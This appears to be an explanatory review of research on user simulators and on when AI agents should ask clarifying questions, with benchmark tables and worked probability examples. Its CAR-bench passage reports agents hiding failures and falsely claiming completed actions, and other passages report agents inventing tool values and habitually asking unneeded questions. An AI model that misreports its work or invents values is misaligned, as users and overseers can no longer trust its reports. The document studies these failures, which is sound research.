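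The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulators. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. This kind of noise arises without anyone designing it, and a simulator that follows its instructions closely produces less of it.

Even these participants may be easier to deal with than real customers, because they were paid to pursue a goal that someone else had chosen. In the larger study, the researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the human transcripts and kept only those in which the person had followed the role with reasonable effort. In a check on 51 transcripts, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that a researcher would have kept. The screening probably removed people who gave up halfway, so the human success rate of 63.6% may itself be too high.

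A simulator that talks more like people doesn't necessarily give more accurate scores. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared several ways of making simulators resemble particular users, on tasks where the human success rate was 61%. With a Llama model playing the user, the simulator that used none of these methods came closest to that rate. The methods' ranking also changed with the measure of accuracy.

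### Users with goals of their own

People with something at stake behave differently from paid role-players. Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model used the messages so far to write the customer's next one. Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

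The simulator matched customers who went on to buy almost exactly, but it made those who didn't buy too keen. Real non-buyers resisted in 25% of their messages and weighed up the purchase in 22%, while simulated ones resisted in only 13.5% and weighed it up in 40%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth. This hardly changed the difference between the two groups, because it also made the simulated buyers more reluctant than real ones.

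A sales pitch is an unusual setting because many of these customers may never have wanted the service. The method also needs a real message to compare with the simulated one, so it can measure how people write before they leave but not whether they leave.

Not all newer models simulate users who are too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had models write the user's next message in about 1,800 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In each conversation, the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user said. Pushing back here means doubting or rejecting what the assistant said, or insisting on one's own position.

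| Who replies | Pushes back after a challenge | Pushes back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Every simulator except Haiku pushes back more than real users do. The Claude models wrote replies for only 200 of the conversations, but real users pushed back at nearly the same rates in those 200 as in the full set.

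Luna objects mainly when the assistant is wrong. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer would never see it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails. In a closer reading of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the claim made by the user it was playing in ten, and no real user corrected their own.

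In tests of contradictory feedback, a simulator like Luna may contradict its earlier message because it knows the right answer, whereas a person is more likely to have forgotten, misspoken or changed their mind. An agent that learns to handle the simulator's contradictions may therefore be no better at handling a person's.

Huang used language models to produce the labels, including which claims were mistaken. The conversations are ordinary chats without an agent's tools. The challenges were also unusually clear. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back. The simulators could choose not to reply but rarely did, while real users left more often after a challenge.

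For agents at work, the best record of real steering comes from programmers. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects, containing 229,000 messages from users. The developers had chosen to install a tool that logs their sessions. For the rates of steering, the researchers used the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supplied about 69% of the data:

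| What happened | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure | 45.7% |
| The user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | About 3% |

The researchers checked candidate language models against human labels, then used one to label the pushback. Much of this pushback isn't noise, since the most common type of user was an expert who kept to a stable goal and corrected details. Users who changed the goal partway accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and 8% of other sessions.

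Agents often rewrite their work after pushback. They later overwrote about 8% of the code they produced, typically because the user had asked for another version. Users left out a further 30%, and 59% reached the saved project. Most sessions still went fairly well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 when a model rated their success. In the 50 worst sessions, users commonly interrupted the agent and ended the session before it had delivered anything useful.

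Even this record may leave out some sessions that developers abandoned. Nobody knows how many, but Baumann and colleagues calculate how far they could lower the average success rating of 73.2. If the missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

These rates can't serve as a target for every simulator. Programmers pushed back in nearly half of their turns, while WildChat users did so in a fifth of replies even after a clear challenge. The definitions of pushback differ, but so does the work, and a programmer whose code fails a test has an obvious reason to complain. Two later benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, base their simulated programmers on the *SWE-chat* sessions, so their simulators are at least modelled on people doing the same kind of work.

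### The case for simulators

Researchers use simulators because they can control them and repeat a call more closely than any group of human callers could. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adds background noise, accents and interruptions to phone calls separately to measure the harm each does. It can replay the same cough or burst of traffic for every agent, so that only the language model's wording varies.

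Simulators also save a lot of time. Bogavelli and colleagues tested twelve voice agents on 1,875 calls each. The calls lasted four to five minutes on average, which comes to 125 to 156 hours of conversation per agent.

Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent, which suggests that faults in the simulator explain few of them. This is reassuring when the simulator is used to compare agents. But in *Lost in Simulation*, people caused most of the failures in their conversations, so a simulator that rarely causes failures also fails to reproduce much of what makes people hard to work with.

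Human ratings are weaker evidence of realism than they appear. Nine annotators preferred Shim and colleagues' difficult simulated users about 70% of the time, but they were comparing them with a simpler simulator, not with real people. Seven reviewers passed all 50 of the *EVA-Bench* conversations they checked, judging that a real caller might plausibly say such things, but a simulated caller can say only plausible things and still be far more patient than most real callers. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model rate realism by whether each message fits the simulator's own profile, goal and background knowledge. This measures how well the simulator follows its prompt more than how closely it resembles a real person.

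A biased simulator could still give the right drop from the clean score to the noisy score if it inflated both equally. This needs checking, because a simulator can be wrong about how much behaviour changes as well as about how common it is. In Huang's results, Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant challenged or endorsed the user, while the rate among real users more than doubled after a challenge.

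Simulators might also rank agents correctly even if every score is too high. Neither of the two τ-bench comparisons can show whether they do, because each had people talk to only one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends testing agents widely with simulators, having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

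## When is a question worth asking if the answer may be wrong or missing?

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does and the expected benefit of that change outweighs the trouble of asking. This depends mostly on how unsure the agent is when the user is reliable, but with a noisy user it also depends on how often the user answers and how often those answers are right.

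### The value of one answer

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the agent assigns probability *p* to the more likely one. If it acts immediately, it succeeds with probability *p*. It could instead ask the user, who names the right meaning with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half.

If the reply backs the likelier meaning, the agent carries on as planned. If the reply names the other one, either the user is right, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *q*, or the agent's guess was right and the user slipped, which has probability *p* × (1 − *q*). The agent should switch only if a correct user is the likelier explanation, and that happens exactly when *q* is larger than *p*. An agent that follows every reply succeeds with probability *q*, and one that ignores them succeeds with probability *p*, so the question adds this much to the chance of success:

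max(0, *q* − *p*)

With *p* = 0.6, the question is worth 0.30 if the user is right 90% of the time, 0.10 at 70%, and nothing at 60%. At 60%, a reply that names the less likely meaning only makes the two meanings equally likely, so the agent has no reason to switch.

If a reply comes with probability *r* and asking costs *c*, the net value is:

*r* × max(0, *q* − *p*) − *c*

Here *c* is on the same scale as success, so a cost of 0.05 means that avoiding the question is worth five percentage points. If only half of the agent's questions get a reply, the 0.30 above falls to 0.15 before the cost. Put another way, the agent should ask only if *q* is larger than *p* + *c*/*r*. With *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05, the user has to be right more than 70% of the time. (This leaves out the cost of waiting for a user who never replies, which can be much larger than the cost of asking.)

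The agent booking the Lisbon trip had two messages that cancelled out, so it had a 50% chance of choosing correctly. An answer helps most at that level of uncertainty, and even a user who is right 70% of the time would raise the agent's chance by 20 percentage points, to 70%.

Questions with more than two options need a slightly richer model of the user. In one such model, from *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017), the user gives the intended answer with probability α and otherwise picks one of the *m* options at random, so the answer is right with probability *q* = α + (1 − α)/*m*. A user who is right 70% of the time on a two-way question has an α of 0.4, which means they pick at random 60% of the time. If the options are equally likely, this user's answer raises the chance of choosing correctly by 0.20 with two options and by 0.32 with five,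 because a blind guess is right less often among five. The paper recommends this model only for short lists, since an option's position in a long list may affect whether people choose it.

This approach is older than language models. Spoken dialogue systems often misheard their users, and Williams and Young (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, used the same kind of model as *ACCORD*, which treats the user's goal as hidden. Their system updated the probabilities of the possible goals after every turn, then chose whether to ask, confirm or act based on expected reward. The same calculation applies when the noise comes from the user, although much of the noise in spoken dialogue came from the speech recogniser.

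### When the stakes are unequal

So far both mistakes have been equally bad. Suppose instead that an agent is 90% sure the user wants some old files deleted. Deleting files the user still needs is a loss of 20 units, and leaving unwanted files in place is a loss of 1. If the agent doesn't ask, it should leave the files in place, because the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, compared with 0.1 × 20 = 2 for deleting them.

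If the agent asks a user who is right 80% of the time, the formula above gives the question a value of zero, because 80% is less than 90%. But if the user says to go ahead, the chance that they still need the files drops from 10% to under 3%, and deletion becomes the better choice. Averaged over both replies, asking lowers the expected loss from 0.90 to 0.58. So an agent can have good reason to check a risky action with a user who is less reliable than its own guess.

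In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this kind of reasoning into an agent. The agent uses a language model to list the possible intentions with probabilities, generate possible answers to each candidate question, and work out how much better its best action would be after each answer. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking for longer when diagnosing an illness, worth 10 points, than when guessing an animal, worth 1.

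In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest of five penalties in one guessing test, Gemini scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0, so the method still overvalued its questions. One likely reason is that a model's stated probabilities are often inaccurate, as Dong and colleagues found for the medical task. None of the main tests of the method varied how reliable the user was.

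### Acting first and letting the user correct

If the user notices and corrects a share *k* of the agent's mistakes, whether or not it asked first, the value of a question falls from *q* − *p* to (1 − *k*) × (*q* − *p*). With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.9 and half of the mistakes corrected, acting at once succeeds 80% of the time and asking first succeeds 95% of the time, so the question is worth 0.15 instead of 0.30. But corrections also take effort, and a user who has to make several may prefer a question.

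*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask the user a question or answer straight away. The agent keeps five guesses about what the user means. For each of five candidate questions, it predicts the user's reply under each guess and scores the answer it would then give. It also estimates what it would learn from a correction if it answered without asking, and subtracts a penalty for messages that run over a word limit.

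On ambiguous factual questions, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and a generous word limit, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its answer ended the conversation. When the user could correct the answer, it asked an average of 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. Its score was about the same in both cases (0.55 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1). The other methods tested asked more questions when corrections were possible, although the chance to fix a wrong answer later should reduce the need to ask first.

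A variant that asked whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty, regardless of whether the reply would improve the result, needed 9.1 questions to score 0.54 on its final answer. Much of what it learned made no difference to that answer.

For some requests, the agent can avoid choosing between asking and guessing by covering several meanings in one answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. With at least some reasoning turned on, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. This approach works only when the user can skim the output, so it doesn't suit tasks such as booking a flight.

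### When asking makes things worse

In theory, free information can't lower an agent's expected reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the standard proof. For any fixed action, the expected reward averaged over the possible answers equals the expected reward now. An agent that chooses after hearing the answer does at least as well on average as one that commits beforehand, because it can always stick with its original choice.

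The proof assumes the agent knows how its user behaves. Suppose the agent's own guess is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6) and the user is right only half the time (*q* = 0.5), but the agent believes the user is right 90% of the time. It follows every reply, and its success rate drops from 60% to 50%. In general, an agent that trusts its user too much loses *p* − *q* whenever *q* is below *p*, in addition to the penalty for asking. To avoid this loss, the agent needs to know whether the user is more reliable than its own guess, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of *q*.

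Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who dismissed 20% of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's model of the user didn't include. With two Llama models, REVOIR's final answers still scored highest. The researchers then raised the share of dismissals in steps to 90%, and report that REVOIR's performance held up while agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning got visibly worse.

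These dismissals are missing answers, so they lower *r* and leave *q* unchanged. An agent that reads "I don't remember exactly" can tell that it has learned nothing, but it can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. The gain from asking was also small to begin with. At the word limit used in this test, REVOIR scores 0.54 with attentive users, and the same model scores 0.49 if it answers directly without asking.

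### Asking the same question again

Asking again can help when an answer is unreliable. With *p* = 0.6 and a user who is right 70% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises success from 70% to 78% if the answers are independent. The two extra questions add an average of about four percentage points each, so they are worth asking only if that gain outweighs the burden of each question.

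Users' mistakes are often not independent. Someone who mistyped will probably get it right the second time, but someone who misunderstood the question or remembers the wrong date will repeat the same answer with the same confidence. Suppose 20 of the 30 percentage points of error come from firm misconceptions and the other 10 from slips. Asking three times then raises success only to about 77%, and further repeats can't raise it above 80%.

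If the agent suspects a misconception, it would do better to ask a different question. Asking "Which date?" twice checks whether the user mistyped, while asking "So you land the day before the wedding?" could reveal that they have the wrong week. Repeating a question also tries the user's patience, which lowers *r*. If the two answers differ, the agent has to work out whether the user made a mistake or changed their mind.

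### Measuring the value lost: RegretBench

In most tests of clarification, the user answers truthfully. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) include a user who sometimes doesn't, and measure whether the agent's questions were worth asking. Their benchmark, RegretBench, consists mainly of about 6,300 ambiguous factual questions, such as where Fort Amsterdam is (several forts have that name). It also includes 377 product searches, which test whether the agent can find out what a shopper wants.

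The agent can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program matches each one to a detail that separates the possible meanings, such as the country, and GPT-5 Nano writes the user's reply. The agent's reward for the dialogue is:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the agent settles on the user's intended meaning and 0 otherwise. A length penalty grows with the number of tokens the agent writes. Other penalties apply to questions that don't separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is settled, and failure to answer before the limit. They also apply to uncertain, off-topic or contradictory replies, for which the user is partly responsible.

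Regret is the difference between this reward and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses questions from a fixed list using information about how the simulated user tends to reply. Normalised regret is regret divided by the planner's gain over answering at once. An agent that does as well as the planner scores 0, and one that asks questions but does no better than answering at once scores 1.

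With cooperative users, models that succeed equally often can earn very different rewards. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both find the right meaning about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 asks 1.2 questions on average and earns 0.66, while Scout asks 2.1 and earns 0.44. K2-Think V2 succeeds 74% of the time but earns −4.24, mainly because each of its roughly four questions lowers its reward about ten times as much as one of Scout's. The token count behind this deduction probably includes the model's reasoning, which a user might never read, so the deduction isn't a good measure of the trouble it causes users.

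Ta and colleagues tried two models with three kinds of user:

| Model | User | Reward | Success | Questions | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 0.57 | 71% | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 0.43 | 67% | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 0.40 | 67% | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 0.56 | 77% | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 0.53 | 77% | 2.0 | 0.79 |
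| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 0.49 | 77% | 2.5 | 0.85 |

With a contradictory user, Qwen asks more than twice as many questions but does only about as well as if it had answered at once. Llama also asks more questions, but it still finds the right meaning almost as often as it does without the contradictions.

Most of the lost reward comes from longer conversations. Qwen's reward is 0.165 lower with the contradictory user than with the cooperative one. Extra text accounts for 0.090 of that drop, lower success for 0.040 and penalties for 0.035. For Llama, extra text accounts for 0.058 of the 0.075 drop. A benchmark that reported only success rates would show almost no decline for Llama, although its users had to answer 50% more questions.

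The reference planner scores about 0.99 whether the user is cooperative or contradictory, judging by the sum of each model's reward and regret. So the contradictory user still reveals enough for a good strategy to find the right meaning nearly every time. This is a fairly mild form of noise, and a user with a firm misconception would be much harder to handle. The planner's questions also seem to carry almost no penalty, so any model that writes full sentences will show some regret, however well it chooses its questions.

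The choice of tasks favours asking. Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for, and their simulator picks the user's meaning at random from the candidates. This keeps *p* low, so a good question nearly always has some value. Yet even with cooperative users, the three models tested on product searches did no better, or barely better, than if they had answered at once, with normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01.

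### Asking early or late

An agent on a long task also has to choose when to ask. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it will reach a step where some detail matters, an answer would then be worth 0.30, and each question carries a penalty of 0.05. Asking at the start is worth 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.04. Waiting until the step comes up is worth 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.075, because the agent usually doesn't have to ask. But users may leave before then. If they reply 90% of the time at the start and 50% of the time an hour later, both plans are worth about 0.03, and waiting is worth less if the agent has to redo work.

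Waiting has another advantage if nobody could have foreseen the question. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied this with OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a desktop computer. They ran each task three times with the original instruction, then with one that a language model had rewritten to spell out what the scoring program would check. They also let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either knowing only that they had failed or with feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

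| Model | Original instruction | Clarified beforehand | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

Feedback after a failure helped more than a clearer instruction, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that some ambiguity appears only during the work. The fairest test of feedback is to compare the last two columns, which both give the agent extra attempts and differ by 4 to 14 points. But the agents never asked anything. A simulated user who saw the scoring details told them what had gone wrong, so the results show the value of a truthful, well-informed correction more than the value of asking a question midway through the task.

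Some of the gain from clearer instructions also came from working around faulty tests. In one task, the user wants the addresses of five self-service machines, but the scoring program accepts only three. The "clarified" instruction asks for three, although a real user would have answered "five", and the agent's success rate rises from zero to 100%.

In research tasks, early questions seem to matter most. In *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote reports on 100 topics from shortened versions of detailed requests. The agent could consult the user once while planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing, asking one or two questions each time. The score, out of 100, averages five measures of how closely the report matches a reference report and covers the original request.

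Every model did better when it could ask the user questions, by 6.4 points on average. The number of questions didn't predict the gain very well. Grok-4.1-Fast consulted the user about once per task and gained 8.0 points, while Gemini-2.5-Pro consulted the user more than three times per task and gained 6.4.

On 30 of the topics, Feng and colleagues also allowed questions at only one stage:

| When the agent could ask | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-4-Maverick |
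|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning (once) | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During research (up to three times) | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing (once) | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At every stage | 78.4 | 63.2 |

One early consultation produced about 90% of the total gain for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so later questions were still useful for Gemini. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the computer-use results. A report's scope is an obvious thing to ask about at the start and affects everything after it, whereas a desktop task can go wrong because nobody thought to mention a file name.

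GPT-5.1 plays a nearly ideal user in this benchmark. It can see the reference report, and its instructions are to answer faithfully and to steer the agent back to the main point if a question misses it. This means *r* and *q* are both close to 1, and even a poor question gets a useful answer. Yet in about 20% of cases the report scored lower than when the agent worked alone. Some of these drops are probably ordinary variation between runs, since Feng and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same task, but some agents may also have made poor use of good answers.

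In one small comparison with people, two human users answered Gemini-2.5-Pro's questions on ten topics. Their answers raised its score by 5.5 points, while the simulated user's answers raised it by 7.2. Ten topics are too few to put much weight on the difference, and the two people had agreed to answer every question.

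## What do agents do with incomplete answers?

An agent that gets a partial reply has to do something about the missing part. In the Lisbon example, "not too expensive" leaves it four options:

- It can ask again more narrowly, for example whether €120 a night is too much.
- It can look the answer up, perhaps in the prices she paid on earlier trips.
- It can assume an answer and say so, by booking a €110 room and telling her how it read the phrase.
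- It can assume an answer silently, by booking the same room and saying nothing.

In most tests, agents that use tools guess and carry on. Chat models that have to choose between asking and answering ask far more often, but many also ask for clarification when the user has already given enough information.

An agent can state an assumption in one sentence, which gives the user a chance to correct it. Otherwise, the user might not discover the assumption until check-in. Most benchmarks can't distinguish stated assumptions from silent ones, because they record whether the agent asked and whether the result was right, but not what the agent disclosed.

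### Do models ask too little or too much?

Luo and colleagues built ClarifyMT-Bench from 1,020 ambiguous requests, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. One example is "Tell me how to reach London", which lacks a starting point. Each request comes with a clarifying question. Language models answered that question in the style of each of the six personas, which gives 6,120 dialogues. Precise and refusing users get two turns, and the other four get three.

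On each turn, the model under test must open with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". The right choice on the first turn is to ask. After the user's first reply, the right choice is to answer precise and refusing users and to question the other four. The table gives accuracy at that point, in percent:

| Model | Precise | Refusing | Partial-vague | Off-focus | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Average |
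|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.8 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 78.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 48.7 | 14.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 83.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 40.7 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
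| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 44.4 | 75.6 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 49.1 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.6 | 72.9 | 36.5 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 57.9 |

On average, the ten models Luo and colleagues tested ask another question in 78% of the cases that call for one and in 45% of the cases that don't. Eight of the ten err more often when they should answer than when they should ask. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that models consistently under-clarify, meaning that they answer too early.

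Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 97.4% with contradictory users, the best result, but only 48.7% with precise users and 14.5% with refusing ones. It asks in 93% of the cases that need a question and 68% of those that don't, which looks more like a habit of asking than an ability to recognise the user's state. A program that always asked would average 66.7%, better than o3 and only about 6 points behind Gemini.

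The gap between a model's two rates of asking is a better guide to whether it can tell these users apart. Gemini and o3 have the smallest gap, at 24 points. Qwen-2.5-72B has the largest, at 50, although two other models are more accurate on average.

Some of the apparent over-clarification may come from the labels. The precise user in the trip-planning example gives a city, dates, a budget and an interest in temples, but doesn't say how many people are going. A model that asks about this is marked wrong, because the persona determines the label. The forced choice also has no option for stating an assumption, so a model that plans the trip for two and says so is counted as having "answered", the same as one that guesses silently.

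Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy, averaged over the models, falls from 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third. But the second-turn scores seem to count a dialogue as correct only if the model also got the first turn right. For every model, the reported score is within a point of its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average in the table. For GPT-4.1, the product is 77.7% × 72.1% = 56.0%, and the reported score is 56.9%. On its own, the second turn averages 71%, so most of the fall comes from earlier errors carried forward. The third turn leaves out precise and refusing users, which probably explains why Gemini's score rises there from 64% to 80%.

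The models still sometimes fail to ask for clarification when they should. Every request is ambiguous on the first turn, but the models answer immediately 23% of the time. After that, Qwen-2.5-7B answers more than half of the users it should question.

The benchmark's accuracy figures measure only the model's decision to ask, because the user's next message is the same whatever the model asks. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 rated the questions and gave them higher ratings when a concrete detail was missing than when the model had to work out what the user actually wanted.

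### A slot table and a guess at the user: ClarifyAgent

To improve these decisions, Luo and colleagues wrapped an ordinary model in a procedure called ClarifyAgent, which runs after each user message:

1. The Perceiver reads the dialogue and marks each slot as filled, unfilled or in conflict.
2. The Forecaster guesses which of the six personas the user fits.
3. The Tracker updates the slot table and signals when every required slot is filled and none is in conflict.
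4. The Planner chooses between asking and answering. It normally answers once it gets the Tracker's signal, but it can also do so if another question is unlikely to produce anything.
5. The Output step writes the question or the answer, and can state an assumption in it.

Here is how the procedure might handle the trip-planning request. The first two rows follow the benchmark's example and the rest are invented.

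| What the user has just said | Destination | Dates | Budget | Persona guess | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a three-day trip | Unfilled | Unfilled | Unfilled | None yet | Ask for the details |
| Somewhere in Japan, in early spring | Unfilled | Unfilled | Unfilled | Partial-vague | Ask for a city and exact dates |
| Kyoto, 12 to 14 March, under $300 in all, staying at a $600 inn | Filled | Filled | Conflict | Contradictory | Ask whether the limit or the inn matters more |
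| The inn, and $900 in all is fine | Filled | Filled | Filled | Precise | Write the plan |

The slots are unchanged after the second message, although the agent has learned the country and the season. The Planner also receives the dialogue, so it can still offer a choice between Kyoto and Tokyo instead of starting again. The outcome depends heavily on how much detail the Perceiver requires. If it had accepted "Japan" as a destination, the agent might have chosen the city for the user.

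The procedure raises average accuracy after the user's first reply from 71.2% to 88.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 57.9% to 88.0% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The best of the other prompting methods reaches 73.0% with Llama and 66.4% with Qwen. Llama improves with every persona, so the gain doesn't come simply from asking more questions. By contrast, telling Llama to reason step by step lowers its accuracy with precise users from 48.3% to 12.7%, because it nearly always asks another question.

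Luo and colleagues also tested the procedure on Qwen with one part removed at a time. Average accuracy fell to 83.0% without the Planner, 82.1% without the Perceiver and 81.5% without the Forecaster. So about four-fifths of the improvement over the bare model remains when the procedure doesn't guess the user's persona. The guess mostly helps with noisy users. Without it, accuracy with partial-vague users drops from 85.8% to 67.2%, while accuracy with precise and refusing users rises.

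The Forecaster's share of the gain may not carry over to real users. It chooses from the same six personas that the designers used to write the replies, and on this benchmark the correct persona determines whether the agent should ask or answer. Real users don't fall into six types with a fixed right action for each.

ClarifyAgent calls the model five times per turn instead of once. This matters more on a long task, where each call may have to include a long history. Luo and colleagues compared the methods only on the second turn, with two small models and no tools, and they didn't check whether the eventual answers were good.

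### Can agents find the answer themselves?

An agent doesn't need to ask the user a question if it can find the answer in its own records. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a voice assistant for drivers, which has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. In 50 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, a driver might ask for a route to Paris when there are several. If the car's stored preferences show that this driver always wants the fastest route, the assistant should choose that one; otherwise, it should ask.

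The in-car assistant's instructions require it to look up whatever it can before asking the driver. It fails the task if it asks for something it could have found. It also fails if it takes a wrong action and then corrects it, since an unexpected change in a moving car could distract the driver.

GPT-5 solved 36% of these tasks in all three attempts, 32% in one or two attempts, and 32% in none. GPT-5.2, a later model, did best, solving 42% every time. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before acting, solved 22% every time. The simulated driver caused few of GPT-5's failures. When the researchers inspected five runs of each task by hand, they found that the simulated driver had made errors in about 3% of them.

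Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they analysed on these tasks to acting too early, which includes both guessing and asking the driver before checking the records. They don't give separate figures for the two, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 prefers to guess or to ask. On a third of the tasks, it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so it can evidently find the right approach but doesn't apply it reliably.

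In another 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a result that the assistant needed, so it should have admitted that it couldn't do what the driver asked. GPT-5 did this in 74% of single attempts. In about 70% of the failures examined, it hid the problem, for example by not mentioning that it couldn't make a weather check that the rules require. GPT-4.1 more often claimed to have done something it hadn't. The gap in these tasks was in the car's system rather than the driver's answers, but an agent with an incomplete answer faces the same choice between disclosing the gap and hiding it.

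### Filling the gap with a guess

If a tool requires a value that the user left out, a model can make one up. Shim and colleagues saw agents invent parameter names when users' messages broke off. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) looked at invented values. For that study, ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real web services. Of the flawed requests, 56% lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm.

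Noisy ToolBench contains 200 clear requests that were altered by hand to include faults such as missing information. Each comes with the question a model should ask and the user's answer. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, eight models asked the right question in an average of 38% of the requests with missing information, and called the right tools with the right values in 32%. OpenAI's o3-mini never asked but still made the correct calls 16% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes guessed right.

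Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that models invent values because they learn by predicting the next word, which rewards filling a gap with something plausible. They didn't test this. Their remedy, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that instructs the model to check before each call whether it has everything the tool requires, and to ask the user if not. The share of right questions rose from 38% to 78%, and the share of correct calls from 32% to 52%, which suggests that these models can ask but don't by default. Performance on clear requests stayed about the same.

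Agents often failed the task even after asking a good question. GPT-4o with this prompt asked the right question 90% of the time, made the correct calls 58% of the time and gave a correct final answer only 36% of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before. A program scored the questions by comparing them with the expected wording, so it may have rejected some good ones.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractWeb-Bench*, found that agents asked even less often in a longer task, building a website. They took 101 detailed descriptions and rewrote each in the style of four users. The minimal user reduced a description of a children's recycling game, with a leaderboard, rewards and a colour scheme, to "Make a recycling game website". The rambling user gave all the details but buried them in talk about the weather and the neighbours' lawns. On each turn, the agent could ask one question,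 write code, inspect the site or submit it. The simulated user answered truthfully but revealed only what the agent asked about.

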